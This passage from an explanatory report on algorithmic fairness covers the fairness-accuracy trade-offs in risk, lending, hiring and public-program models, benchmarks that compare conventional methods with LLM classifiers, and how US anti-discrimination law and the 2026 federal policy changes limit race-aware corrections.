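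They then estimated the loss from fairness constraints using the records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, the source of the COMPAS dispute. They trained a new risk model without race as an input and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A single cut-off detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The table shows the effects of imposing a constraint, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

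| Constraint | Detainees whom the single cut-off would have released | Estimated rise in violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The strictest constraint changed 1.7 times as many detentions as the mildest, but the rise in crime was more than twice as large. This is expected if the rise in crime is roughly quadratic in the number of changed decisions.

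The same effect can look large or small depending on the unit. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and that a court detains 300 people, including 100 of those 200. If violent crime rises by 9% while the court still detains 300 people, nine more dangerous defendants go free and nine more harmless ones go to jail. Accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points.

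### Cheap corrections: public programs with few places

Three years later, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, reported almost no cost in four settings where an organisation had to choose whom to help:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
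- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year, and wanted to find the dangerous ones first.
- El Salvador's education ministry had support for a limited number of students at risk of dropping out. The researchers selected 10,000 from yearly cohorts of about 300,000.
- DonorsChoose, a site where teachers ask the public to fund classroom supplies, supplied public data for a hypothetical program to help 1,000 struggling requests.

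Researchers kept the number of places in a program fixed and gave each group its own cut-off, so that the program would reach the same share of the people in need from each group (equal true-positive rates). They set the cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on a later period.

Without the correction, the model in Johnson County reached white people in need at a rate about 50% higher than for others in need, and the disparity among students was as high as 250%. The correction greatly reduced these gaps and changed precision by no more than one percentage point in any setting.

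None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence that the interventions don't reduce precision. For a list of 500 people of whom about half turn out to need help, precision varies by about two points by chance, so a test on a single period could easily miss a one-point loss. The estimated changes were small over several periods and in four settings, which is better evidence that any loss is small.

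### Why the costs differed

When a program has a fixed number of places, every fairness correction replaces one person with another. The expected loss in correct selections is the difference between their chances of having the outcome. If a program replaces 50 of its 500 people with others who are five percentage points less likely to need help, it can expect to lose 2.5 correct selections, or half a percentage point of precision.

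The number of swaps needed depends on the fairness criterion. Equal true-positive rates let a group with more need receive more places, but equal selection rates do not, so the correction must also offset the difference in base rates. In the running example, equal true-positive rates would require no correction, while equal selection rates would require selecting 200 more people from B or 200 fewer from A.

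Correcting a disparity could reduce accuracy even if base rates were equal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk but more high-risk people in one. A single cut-off still led to more detentions in that group, and equalizing the detention rates would have required detaining lower-risk people from the other group.

Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that short lists also helped. A short list has a high cut-off, where many people on either side need help, so a small shift in the cut-off finds enough of them. Further down the ranking, a program has to go through more people to find each additional one in need. This is plausible, but when they varied the length of the list in Johnson County, the correction barely changed precision at any length. They also expect the correction to reduce accuracy more where the data predict much less well for one group than for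 another, because the cut-offs then have to move further and let in more mistakes.

The correction may not last when a group is small. Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort in Johnson County. When the researchers chose the best model for each group separately, part of the disparity returned in the next period, apparently because they had overestimated precision for Hispanic people and so given them too few places. This approach performed as well as a single model with separate cut-offs only when they resampled the data to make Hispanic people more than 20% of the population.

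### What the benchmarks found

Comparisons of many methods on the same data show how much of the accuracy loss comes from a poor choice of method. The largest, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), covered six datasets, 11 tasks and more than 11,000 trained models. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model's decisions after training could match the best available trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates. Agarwal and colleagues had found that such adjustments sometimes made more errors than their own method, but the later study controlled for two factors that had distorted earlier comparisons. Its results suggest that a developer who is allowed to use each applicant's group to make decisions can train the most accurate model first and decide on the correction later.

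A more recent benchmark, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason for confidence in any single method. It tested eight conventional methods with four types of model, along with eight methods that use a large language model as the classifier. The table shows some of the results for two tasks, predicting income from census records and predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data. The gaps are the differences between the selection rates of men and women.

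| Method | Census accuracy | Census gap, points | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 84.9% | 18.1 | 64.6% | 28.4 |
| Adjusting correlations in the training data | 84.5% | 13.3 | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Training against a second model that tries to detect the group | 84.1% | 4.8 | 65.0% | 34.8 |
| Equalizing error rates after training | 82.6% | 10.5 | 60.9% | 4.0 |
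| Changing uncertain decisions after training | 77.6% | 3.6 | 64.7% | 5.7 |
| Average of all eight conventional methods | 83.4% | 10.8 | 64.4% | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 26.2 | 64.2% | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight methods | 78.5% | 15.4 | 61.4% | 13.1 |

On the COMPAS data, one method removed more than three quarters of the gap with no loss of accuracy. The method that did best on the census data widened the COMPAS gap, and even on the census data it more than doubled the gap in true-positive rates, from 9.6 to 21.8 points. Changing uncertain decisions had almost no effect on accuracy on COMPAS but lowered it by over seven points on the census data, leaving a model only about two points more accurate than predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000.

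These results are compatible with the 2023 benchmark. Li and colleagues averaged each method over four types of model, so the corrections they applied after training did not always start from the most accurate type.

Overall accuracy can also hide gains for one group and losses for another. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined eight methods on tabular data and found that gains for one group came with corresponding losses for the other. Choosing the least discriminatory of several ordinary models may avoid some of the accuracy loss, but among the random forests that Hays and colleagues trained on mortgage data, this choice could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

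### Language models as classifiers

Li and colleagues used a language model as a classifier by turning each person's record into a sentence and asking the model to predict the outcome, usually after showing it 16 examples. They tried to reduce bias by choosing which examples to show, for instance by taking half from each group, or by changing the examples' labels.

Across six tasks, the conventional methods were 11% more accurate on average than the language models, and their gaps in selection rates were 48% smaller. When the two census tasks were repeated with stronger language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking), the conventional methods still did significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. GPT-5 without examples came close on accuracy, at 83.3%, but its gap between men and women was 26 points. Newer models may do better.

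Earlier studies had reported more favourable results for language models. Li and colleagues traced much of the difference to those studies' use of test data with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When they used data with the natural proportions instead, the average gap in selection rates more than doubled. Balancing the data makes the groups' base rates equal, which removes one cause of the gap.

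Some of the increase in other gaps may be noise. Each natural test set had 512 people and would include about 170 women, fewer than 20 of them with incomes above $50,000. A true-positive rate calculated from so few people can be far off by chance.

The conventional methods also learned from the whole training set, not just 16 examples. Fine-tuning language models on the whole set improved their results substantially, but they were still not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any comparison and predicted better in only 37.5% of comparisons.

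### When better information improves both

Developers face a trade-off between fairness and accuracy only if they already get as much as possible out of their data, and many do not. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a court sorts Black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk but labels every white defendant 20%, the average for both races. The scores are calibrated, yet a cut-off of 30% detains only Black defendants. Using the ignored information about white defendants would make the decisions more accurate and narrow the gap in detention rates.

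Property taxes are a real case on a much larger scale. US counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated market value. When an assessor has little information, the estimates tend towards the average, so the county overvalues cheap homes and their owners pay too much. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied 26 million sales in 95% of US counties and counted assessments as fairer if they reduced this pattern.

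The first comparison was between a model that used three characteristics of each property and one that used all those available. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those. The second comparison added public census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing assessments. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both improved in 229 of those.

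This is strong evidence that better data can help, but weaker evidence about classifiers under a fairness constraint. Most counties showed no significant change in both measures. The models also estimate prices instead of making yes-or-no decisions. A model that got every price right would be perfectly fair by this measure, whereas a perfectly accurate hiring model can still fail demographic parity.

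In property taxes, more accuracy does not guarantee more fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal can correct an error, but if mostly wealthy owners appeal, the tax becomes more regressive.

### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

These losses in accuracy all depend on the recorded outcomes. If the employer in the running example again selects 100 more people from B, of whom 30 have good records and 70 have bad ones, measured accuracy falls by two points. But if supervisors unfairly marked down 30 good workers among those 70, then 60 of the 100 are good workers and 40 are not. Selecting them corrects 60 mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so true accuracy rises by one point.

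Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that something like this happens with COMPAS. They trained models on the COMPAS data and adjusted them until Black defendants and others received high-risk ratings at nearly equal rates. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and by 4.5% for everyone else. The outcome in this test was whether COMPAS itself had scored the person above five out of ten, so the loss measures disagreement with COMPAS and reveals little about crime.

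According to records of who reoffended, the adjusted model wrongly rated three people high risk, down from 90. But it rated 421 people low risk who had a recorded reoffence, up from 231, so total errors rose from 321 to 424. The model probably reached parity by rating very few people high risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that this loss of accuracy is overstated, because the records count arrests, and police arrest Black people more readily. They cite estimates that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of illegal drug users.

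Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that the measured loss of accuracy is unreliable, but they do not show that true accuracy rose. Unequal policing can leave many offences by white people unrecorded, but that does not make a Black defendant's recorded offence false. Rating more Black defendants low risk improves true accuracy only where police arrested people who had done nothing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai offer some evidence of such arrests, such as lower conviction rates among Black people arrested for violent crimes. But if the other records were correct, more than 50 of the 190 additional "reoffenders" would have to be innocent for the adjusted model to be more accurate, and nobody has the data to check.

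### Outcomes that nobody observed

Sometimes the outcome is missing, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them. This makes a fairness intervention's effect on accuracy especially hard to measure, because the people a fairer model would newly approve or release are often those whose outcomes are unknown.

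Rejected applicants may differ from approved ones with the same record. For example, a loan officer may have approved some applicants because they explained a missed payment convincingly in an interview. If the data leave out the interview, a model trained on approved borrowers will underestimate the risk of lending to other applicants who missed a payment.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez propose a way to look for a better model. A model is on their fairness-accuracy frontier if no rival beats it. To beat it, a rival must make no more mistakes in either group, have no larger gap in selection rates, and do better on at least one of these measures. The alternative screener in the search for a less discriminatory model would beat the original, because both make 200 mistakes in A and 120 in B, and the alternative has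 a smaller gap in selection rates.

The worst-case test fills in each missing outcome to match the current model's decision. It assumes that people the model would reject would have defaulted and that those it would approve would have repaid. The current model then makes no mistakes about these people, which is the least favorable assumption for an alternative model. An alternative that still outperforms the current model would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

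For example, suppose the current model would reject all 100 past applicants with a certain record. Loan officers approved 70 of them, of whom 60 repaid and ten defaulted. Even under the test's assumption that the other 30 would have defaulted, approving all 100 would be right 60 times and rejecting them all 40 times. If the officers had approved only 40 and 35 had repaid, the test would be inconclusive, because approving all 100 would be right just 35 times under the same assumption.

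When some alternative model performs better in this way, Liu, Molinari and Velez show how to construct a single model that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap in selection rates. The model does not need an applicant's group as an input.

The method requires known outcomes for every type of applicant, including some who repaid and some who defaulted. A lender that has always rejected everyone below a fixed score has no outcomes for those people, so it cannot use the method. The worst-case result also assumes unlimited data, and a statistical test for real samples is still in development.

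They do provide such a test under the stronger assumption that the recorded information accounts for any link between approval and repayment. The test gives more weight to borrowers who were unlikely to be approved, so a borrower whose type had a one in four chance of approval counts as four people. It starts from the hypothesis that no less discriminatory alternative exists and rejects it if the data show a large enough improvement. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on unrecorded interviews. The paper does not yet apply either version to real data.

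### Accuracy, profit and the people selected

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but few organisations do. The earlier lender's best cut-off is a 75% chance of repayment because a default costs it three times what a repaid loan earns. Suppose it lowers the cut-off to 65% for group B as a fairness correction and approves 100 more people, each with a 70% chance of repaying. About 70 repay and 30 default, so the lender makes about 40 more correct decisions than if it had rejected them all. But it earns about 70 units on the repaid loans and loses about 90 on the defaults, so the correction reduces profit by about 20 units even though it improves accuracy.

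Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier mortgage study, by Khern-am-nuai and a colleague, in which these measures also diverged. The researchers trained a model on US mortgage decisions from 2019 and used the reductions method to narrow the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. Overall accuracy fell by about three points, but accuracy for Black applicants fell by almost 15. The average loan shrank by 36%.

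The false-positive rate more than quadrupled, and the study concluded that the fairer model would cost the lender money. That may be true, but a false positive in this data is an application that the model approves and a past lender rejected, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid. The additional approvals could bring heavy losses or thousands of good customers.

The people affected may also judge an intervention's effects differently from the organisation. In Broward County, equalising detention rates would have meant releasing some dangerous defendants and jailing an equal number of less dangerous ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated every detention as equally harmful, although detention is much worse for people who lose a job or the care of a child. In Johnson County, a swap that hardly changed precision still took a place from one person and gave it to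 another. Of the lender's 100 extra borrowers, 70 got a loan they could repay, but the other 30 may have ended up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

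## Legal limits on using race or sex to correct a model

Giving each group its own cut-off is usually the most accurate way to narrow a gap in selection rates, but US law forbids employers to do this with tests. A correction for disparate impact can itself be disparate treatment. In the earlier bell-curve example, the employer reached an impact ratio of 0.8 by requiring a score of 60 from group A and 57.5 from group B. About 99 of every 1,000 applicants from A would score between the two cut-offs. If the groups were races or sexes, each of those applicants could complain that the employer had rejected them and accepted someone from B with the same score.

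The employer would have few defences. The EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* states that an employer breaks the law if race or sex was "a motivating factor" for a practice, even if other factors also motivated it. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. The employer also can't argue that Title VII required it to balance its workforce, because the Act states that it does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance.

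### The New Haven firefighters

The leading case on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano*. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a test-design firm $100,000 to write the exams, according to the U.S. Supreme Court. The firm's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them on duty, and surveyed a disproportionate number of minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favour white candidates. White candidates still passed at much higher rates.

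| Exam | White candidates passing | Black candidates passing | Hispanic candidates passing | Impact ratios (Black, Hispanic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 0.54, 0.34 |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 0.59, 0.59 |

City rules allowed promotions only from the top of the list. All ten candidates eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic. The city threw out the results, saying it feared a disparate-impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who would probably have been promoted sued for disparate treatment, and the Court ruled for them 5–4.

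The city had rejected the test results because the high scorers were white, and the majority treated that as a decision based on race, however good the intention. The Court then asked whether fear of disparate-impact liability could excuse it. The firefighters argued that it never could, or at most only if the employer was actually violating the disparate-impact provision. The Court thought the second rule would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill". The city argued that good faith should be enough, but the Court thought this would lead employers to act on race at the first sign of a disparity, which would produce quotas in practice.

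It settled on a standard between the two. An employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for that impact.

New Haven did not have a strong basis in evidence for believing it would be liable for disparate impact. Nobody disputed that the pass rates established a prima facie case, although by the z test only the gap between white and Hispanic candidates for lieutenant was statistically significant. But the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative, and it had little evidence of either. It argued that weighting the written and oral parts differently would have put Black candidates in contention for promotion, but it could not show that the new weights would identify good officers equally well.

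An impact ratio below 0.8 is therefore a weak justification for correcting a model by race. A firm that has compared many models may be better placed than New Haven was, because it has measured how well each alternative performs. If it found an equally accurate screener with a much smaller racial gap, it has evidence that keeping the old one could make it liable.

The Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But once people have taken the test, they have a legitimate expectation that the employer will not judge them by race. Frank Ricci, the lead plaintiff, who is dyslexic, said he had studied 8 to 13 hours a day for the test and paid a neighbour to read the books onto tape.

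Few applicants prepare like that for a hiring classifier, but the distinction still applies. Suppose the employer in the running example scored 2,000 applicants, saw a ratio of 0.6, and rescored the same people with the alternative screener, which selects 450 from A instead of 500. At least 50 people from A would lose a place they had already won, which closely resembles what happened in New Haven. If the employer introduced the alternative before next year's applicants applied, none of them would have won a place yet.

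### The ban on adjusting scores

When Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, it also banned race-norming, in which a testing agency reports each candidate's rank within their own racial group. More broadly, the ban forbids employers to adjust the scores on job-related tests, set different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" because of a candidate's race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

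This rules out most corrections that developers apply after training. The provision expressly describes separate cut-offs. The repair methods of Hacker and of Feldman and colleagues adjust scores by group, and the random reversals that Hardt and colleagues use to reach equalized odds alter results by group. The text has no exception for corrections that make the model more accurate, such as a lower cut-off for a group whose scores understate how many of its members are qualified.

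It is less clear which classifiers count as tests. A scored questionnaire seems to count, but a program that ranks CVs might not. An employer that persuaded a court that its classifier was not a test would still face the general ban on disparate treatment. In *Ricci*, the Court reasoned that since an employer cannot rescore a test by race, it cannot take the bigger step of discarding the test for the same purpose.

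### Which methods carry the most risk

The legal exposure of a method depends mainly on when it uses the protected attribute.

| Method | Where it uses the attribute | Exposure under Title VII |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate cut-offs, or scores adjusted by group | In the decision about each applicant | Very high: the ban on score adjustment covers tests, and the ban on disparate treatment covers the rest |
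| Fairness constraint during training | In training only | Unsettled: every applicant faces the same formula, but the developer built it to reach a racial or sexual ratio |
| Choice among models trained without the attribute | Only in measuring each model's disparity | Lowest, though someone could still challenge the motive |

Repairing biased labels is hard to place in the table. A developer who finds that a supervisor marked down good workers and corrects those records is fixing errors. A developer who switches a fixed share of group B's labels from bad to good, without checking whether they were wrong, is much closer to adjusting scores by group.

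The legality of disparate learning processes, which use race or sex only in training, is the hardest to determine. Supporters can cite *Ricci*, because training happens before anyone applies and is a kind of test design. But the decision to use a model is an employment practice, and race was plainly a motivating factor in a model built to meet a racial ratio.

### Correction by proxy

Computer scientists developed disparate learning processes partly to comply with this law. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue that the attempt backfires.

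Lipton and colleagues invented a set of 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for the men and five for the women. The women also had longer hair on average, which had not affected hiring. When Lipton and colleagues trained a model on these records with the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues, it brought the hiring rates for men and women close to equal by rewarding long hair. Several women with at least 12 years' experience lost jobs they would have won under the old practice because their hair was short, and several less experienced men gained jobs because theirs was long.

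Suppose a model counts every two centimetres of hair as a year of experience and requires a total of 14 years. A woman with 12 years' experience and two centimetres of hair scores 13 and fails. A man with six years' experience and 20 centimetres of hair scores 16 and passes. The model is not given applicants' sex when it scores them, so it can only raise women's selection rate by rewarding traits that women tend to have. The rejected woman would struggle to bring a disparate-impact claim, because men's and women's overall selection rates are nearly equal.

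Employers have no good reason to record hair length, so Lipton and colleagues also used real data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other inputs, such as country and research interests, only weakly indicated sex. On the half of the data held back for testing, the constrained model rejected 43 students whom an ordinary model would have admitted. Five of them were women, whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants.

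The harm to five women out of several thousand applicants is small, but the incentive it creates could matter more. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours applicants to sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to machine learning. A model meant to help women therefore lowers the chances of a woman who wants to enter a male-dominated field.

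If the inputs completely reveal sex, a flexible enough model can infer each applicant's sex and in effect apply separate cut-offs, even without a column labelled "sex". Lipton and colleagues see no reason to treat this as less suspect than using the attribute openly. A developer could even improve the result by adding inputs that predict sex but have nothing to do with the job.

They also prove that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach any given pair of selection rates. Once an employer has decided how many people to take from each group, it makes the fewest mistakes by taking those most likely to be qualified, because any other selection of the same numbers would pass over someone more likely to be qualified.

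The next table compares the two approaches on public data. Each ratio is the listed group's rate of positive predictions divided by everyone else's. The last column gives the best ratio that separate cut-offs could reach while matching the constrained model's accuracy.

| Prediction and group | No correction | Covariance method | Separate cut-offs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income, women | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
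| Credit-card default, women | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Response to bank marketing, married people | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Employee departure, married people | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer departure, married people | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The experiments exaggerate the contrast. The covariance method is an approximation, and on the first two tasks it failed to narrow the gap at all. On the credit data it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%, so the separate cut-offs could lose a lot of accuracy in narrowing the gap and still match it. Later methods, such as the reductions approach, hit their targets more closely. The proof doesn't depend on these results, but it assumes that the developer knows each person's true chance of having the outcome.

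The law therefore steers employers away from separate cut-offs for each group, the most accurate method and the easiest to explain. Separate cut-offs keep the best candidates in each group ahead of the rest of that group, and a developer can restrict them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place. Lipton and colleagues think policymakers could reason about two visible cut-offs more easily than about a setting inside a training program. That is a good argument for changing the law, but employers have to comply with it until it changes.

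### Whether race-aware design is discrimination at all

Scholars disagree about how far the prohibition reaches. Ho and Xiang (2020) worry in *Affirmative Algorithms* that courts will treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". Their concern rests on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds public bodies, and especially on the university admissions cases. Those cases required individual consideration of each applicant and barred fixed numerical weights for race, whatever their purpose, and a classifier that uses race relies on numerical weights.

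Ho and Xiang looked to the cases on government contracts for a legal basis for using race or sex to correct a model. Those cases have long permitted explicit racial and gender preferences, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. But the Supreme Court has required strong evidence of past discrimination before a public body can use race as a remedy, and a developer who knows only that a model's selection rates differ between groups does not have that evidence.

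Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, is more optimistic. Bent considers an employer that predicts who would make a good fire captain and lets the program use race to offset the disparity a race-blind version would produce. Bent argues that voluntary plans of this kind should survive both *Ricci* and the ban on race-norming. When the employer is a public body, Bent argues, at least some forms should also survive strict scrutiny, the demanding test courts apply when a government classifies people by race.

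The best precedent for voluntary plans is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). The Supreme Court upheld a plan that reserved half the places in a factory's craft-training program for Black workers until their share of craft jobs matched their share of the local labour force. *Weber* helps an employer that wants to recruit or train more people from one group, but it is weak support for separate cut-offs, because Congress passed the ban on adjusting scores 12 years later.

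In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) objects to how both of these articles frame the question. Kim argues that defending a method as affirmative action concedes that it discriminates against white people and needs a special justification, which is hard to establish under affirmative action doctrine. This defense also implies that the model was a neutral measure of merit until its developers considered race, when in fact they had already chosen the label, the inputs and the data. In Kim's view, taking race into account to prevent bias is not automatically discrimination.

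This argument is strongest for the choice among neutral models. The original screener and its alternative both make 320 mistakes, and nobody was entitled to the original because the employer trained it first. An applicant from A who would have passed the original but not the alternative has lost an advantage that came from luck. The argument is weaker for a constraint that lowers accuracy from 84% to 82%, since the employer then gives up some qualified people to reach a ratio. It gives little support to separate cut-offs, where two people with identical files get different answers because of their group.

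All three articles predate two important Supreme Court rulings. In 2023 the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups on the same terms, which makes it easier for a white or male applicant to challenge a correction. These decisions weaken Bent's constitutional argument the most.

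### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Its opinion, which the EEOC's chair had requested, went much further than any court had.

The Office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, and that employers who are liable for those effects alone will watch racial outcomes and adjust their decisions to avoid lawsuits, as New Haven did. It reasons that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, it also forbids the government to push employers into doing so. To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office reads disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent to discriminate. It relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights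 Act in a similar way.

The order of proof stays the same, but each step becomes harder for the person complaining.

| Step | Title VII's text | The opinion's reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disparity | The complainant shows that a particular practice causes it | The complainant must set out facts showing causation from the start of the case, and later prove it |
| Justification | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | A rational link to a valid business purpose is enough, and courts should presume that common requirements are job-related |
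| Alternative | The complainant shows that the employer refuses to adopt one | The alternative must be equally effective, including in cost, and the employer wins if that is reasonably debatable |

Almost any trained classifier would satisfy the second step. Since 40% of all applicants in the running example are qualified, even a model with 45% precision would be a rational way to choose. The third step would have settled the dispute between Upstart and its monitor in the company's favour, because the two reasonably disagreed about what counted as equal accuracy. The opinion also seems to require an alternative in every case, whereas the statute lets a complainant win without one if the employer cannot justify its practice.

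The Office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power over both kinds of requirement. The Office answers that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests suggested intentional discrimination. That is a fair reading of the history, but the Court ruled against the company without finding that intent.

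In the opinion, the Office says that even race-neutral actions count as intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". Read broadly, this would cover training a model with a fairness constraint, and perhaps also choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. But the Office also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less discriminatory practice as a sign of discrimination. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because an employer that found such a model could be in legal trouble whether it adopted the model or refused it.

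The concern about pressure has some support. In *Ricci*, the majority warned of quotas and expressly left open whether a fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Court said liability based on a statistical disparity alone would raise "serious constitutional questions". Vendors that rebuild their models until the ratio reaches 0.8 are responding to the kind of pressure the Office describes. But removing an input that predicts little and excludes many people is very different from imposing a quota, and the opinion gives little weight to that difference.

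The opinion does not cover age. Disparate-impact claims over age arise under a separate statute, and the Office says they do not raise the same problems.

### The critics' replies

On 1 July, a group of former EEOC officials published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials say Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination, because since 1964 it has also forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They argue that presuming common requirements to be job-related contradicts both the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions. They distinguish *Callais*, which concerned race-based redistricting by a legislature, from cases about a company's hiring test. They also say the Office cited no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers into race-based decisions.

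They also object that the Office relied on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection", while the majority found a way to apply both parts of Title VII.

The critics have the stronger argument about the statute. In 1991 Congress put the burden of proving business necessity on the employer, and "necessity" normally means more than rational or convenient. The critics' suggestion that the Court has already addressed the constitutional question is weaker, because the *Ricci* majority said it had not.

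In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC who also signed the rebuttal, worries that employers will stop checking whether their classifiers work. Burrows argues that under civil-rights law, the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Under the Justice Department's reading, an employer could often avoid that question. The department sees this as a benefit, and said the opinion would let businesses use tests related to job performance without fear of a lawsuit over the results.

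The opinion guides the executive branch, whose agencies normally follow the Office's advice. Husch Blackwell points out that it does not bind courts, amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court. A judge may still find it persuasive.

### What is left of the target

Federal agencies have moved quickly in the same direction. At the end of June 2026, the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers could previously cite good-faith reliance on the guidelines as a defence, but Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that they no longer can. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that in October the commission voted to drop its 2012 guidance on screening out applicants with criminal records.

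The Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, are still in force but may soon be rescinded. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The EEOC said its action would not change how other agencies use the Guidelines, but OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has already removed them from its hiring regulations, citing the June opinion.

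Lenders have also lost a federal reason to check their models for disparate impact. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed disparate impact from the bureau's credit-discrimination regulation. In August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said it would stop bringing disparate-impact cases. Its reasons, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, are that these cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The FTC would probably no longer challenge a system like Rite Aid's facial recognition solely for unequal error rates.

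Title VII has not changed, and rejected applicants can still sue under it. Courts hearing these cases will apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents, including *Griggs*. The loss of the Guidelines would remove an official threshold that courts had already declined to treat as law, and significance tests would work as before. But applicants lose an agency with the power to demand an employer's records and the money to pay for experts.

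Credit is more exposed than hiring because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, unlike Title VII, does not spell out a disparate-impact test, so borrowers had relied more on the regulation. Mortgage applicants can also use the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in *Inclusive Communities*.

If an employer ignores a ratio of 0.6, the federal government is now unlikely to object, but a rejected applicant might sue. If the employer corrects the ratio by using a separate cut-off for each group, both the government and a rejected applicant have a strong case against it. The safest course is to check that the model predicts good work, compare it with other neutral models before anyone applies, and record how each performed. These steps would help the employer defend a disparate-impact suit and give an applicant from the other group less to complain about.

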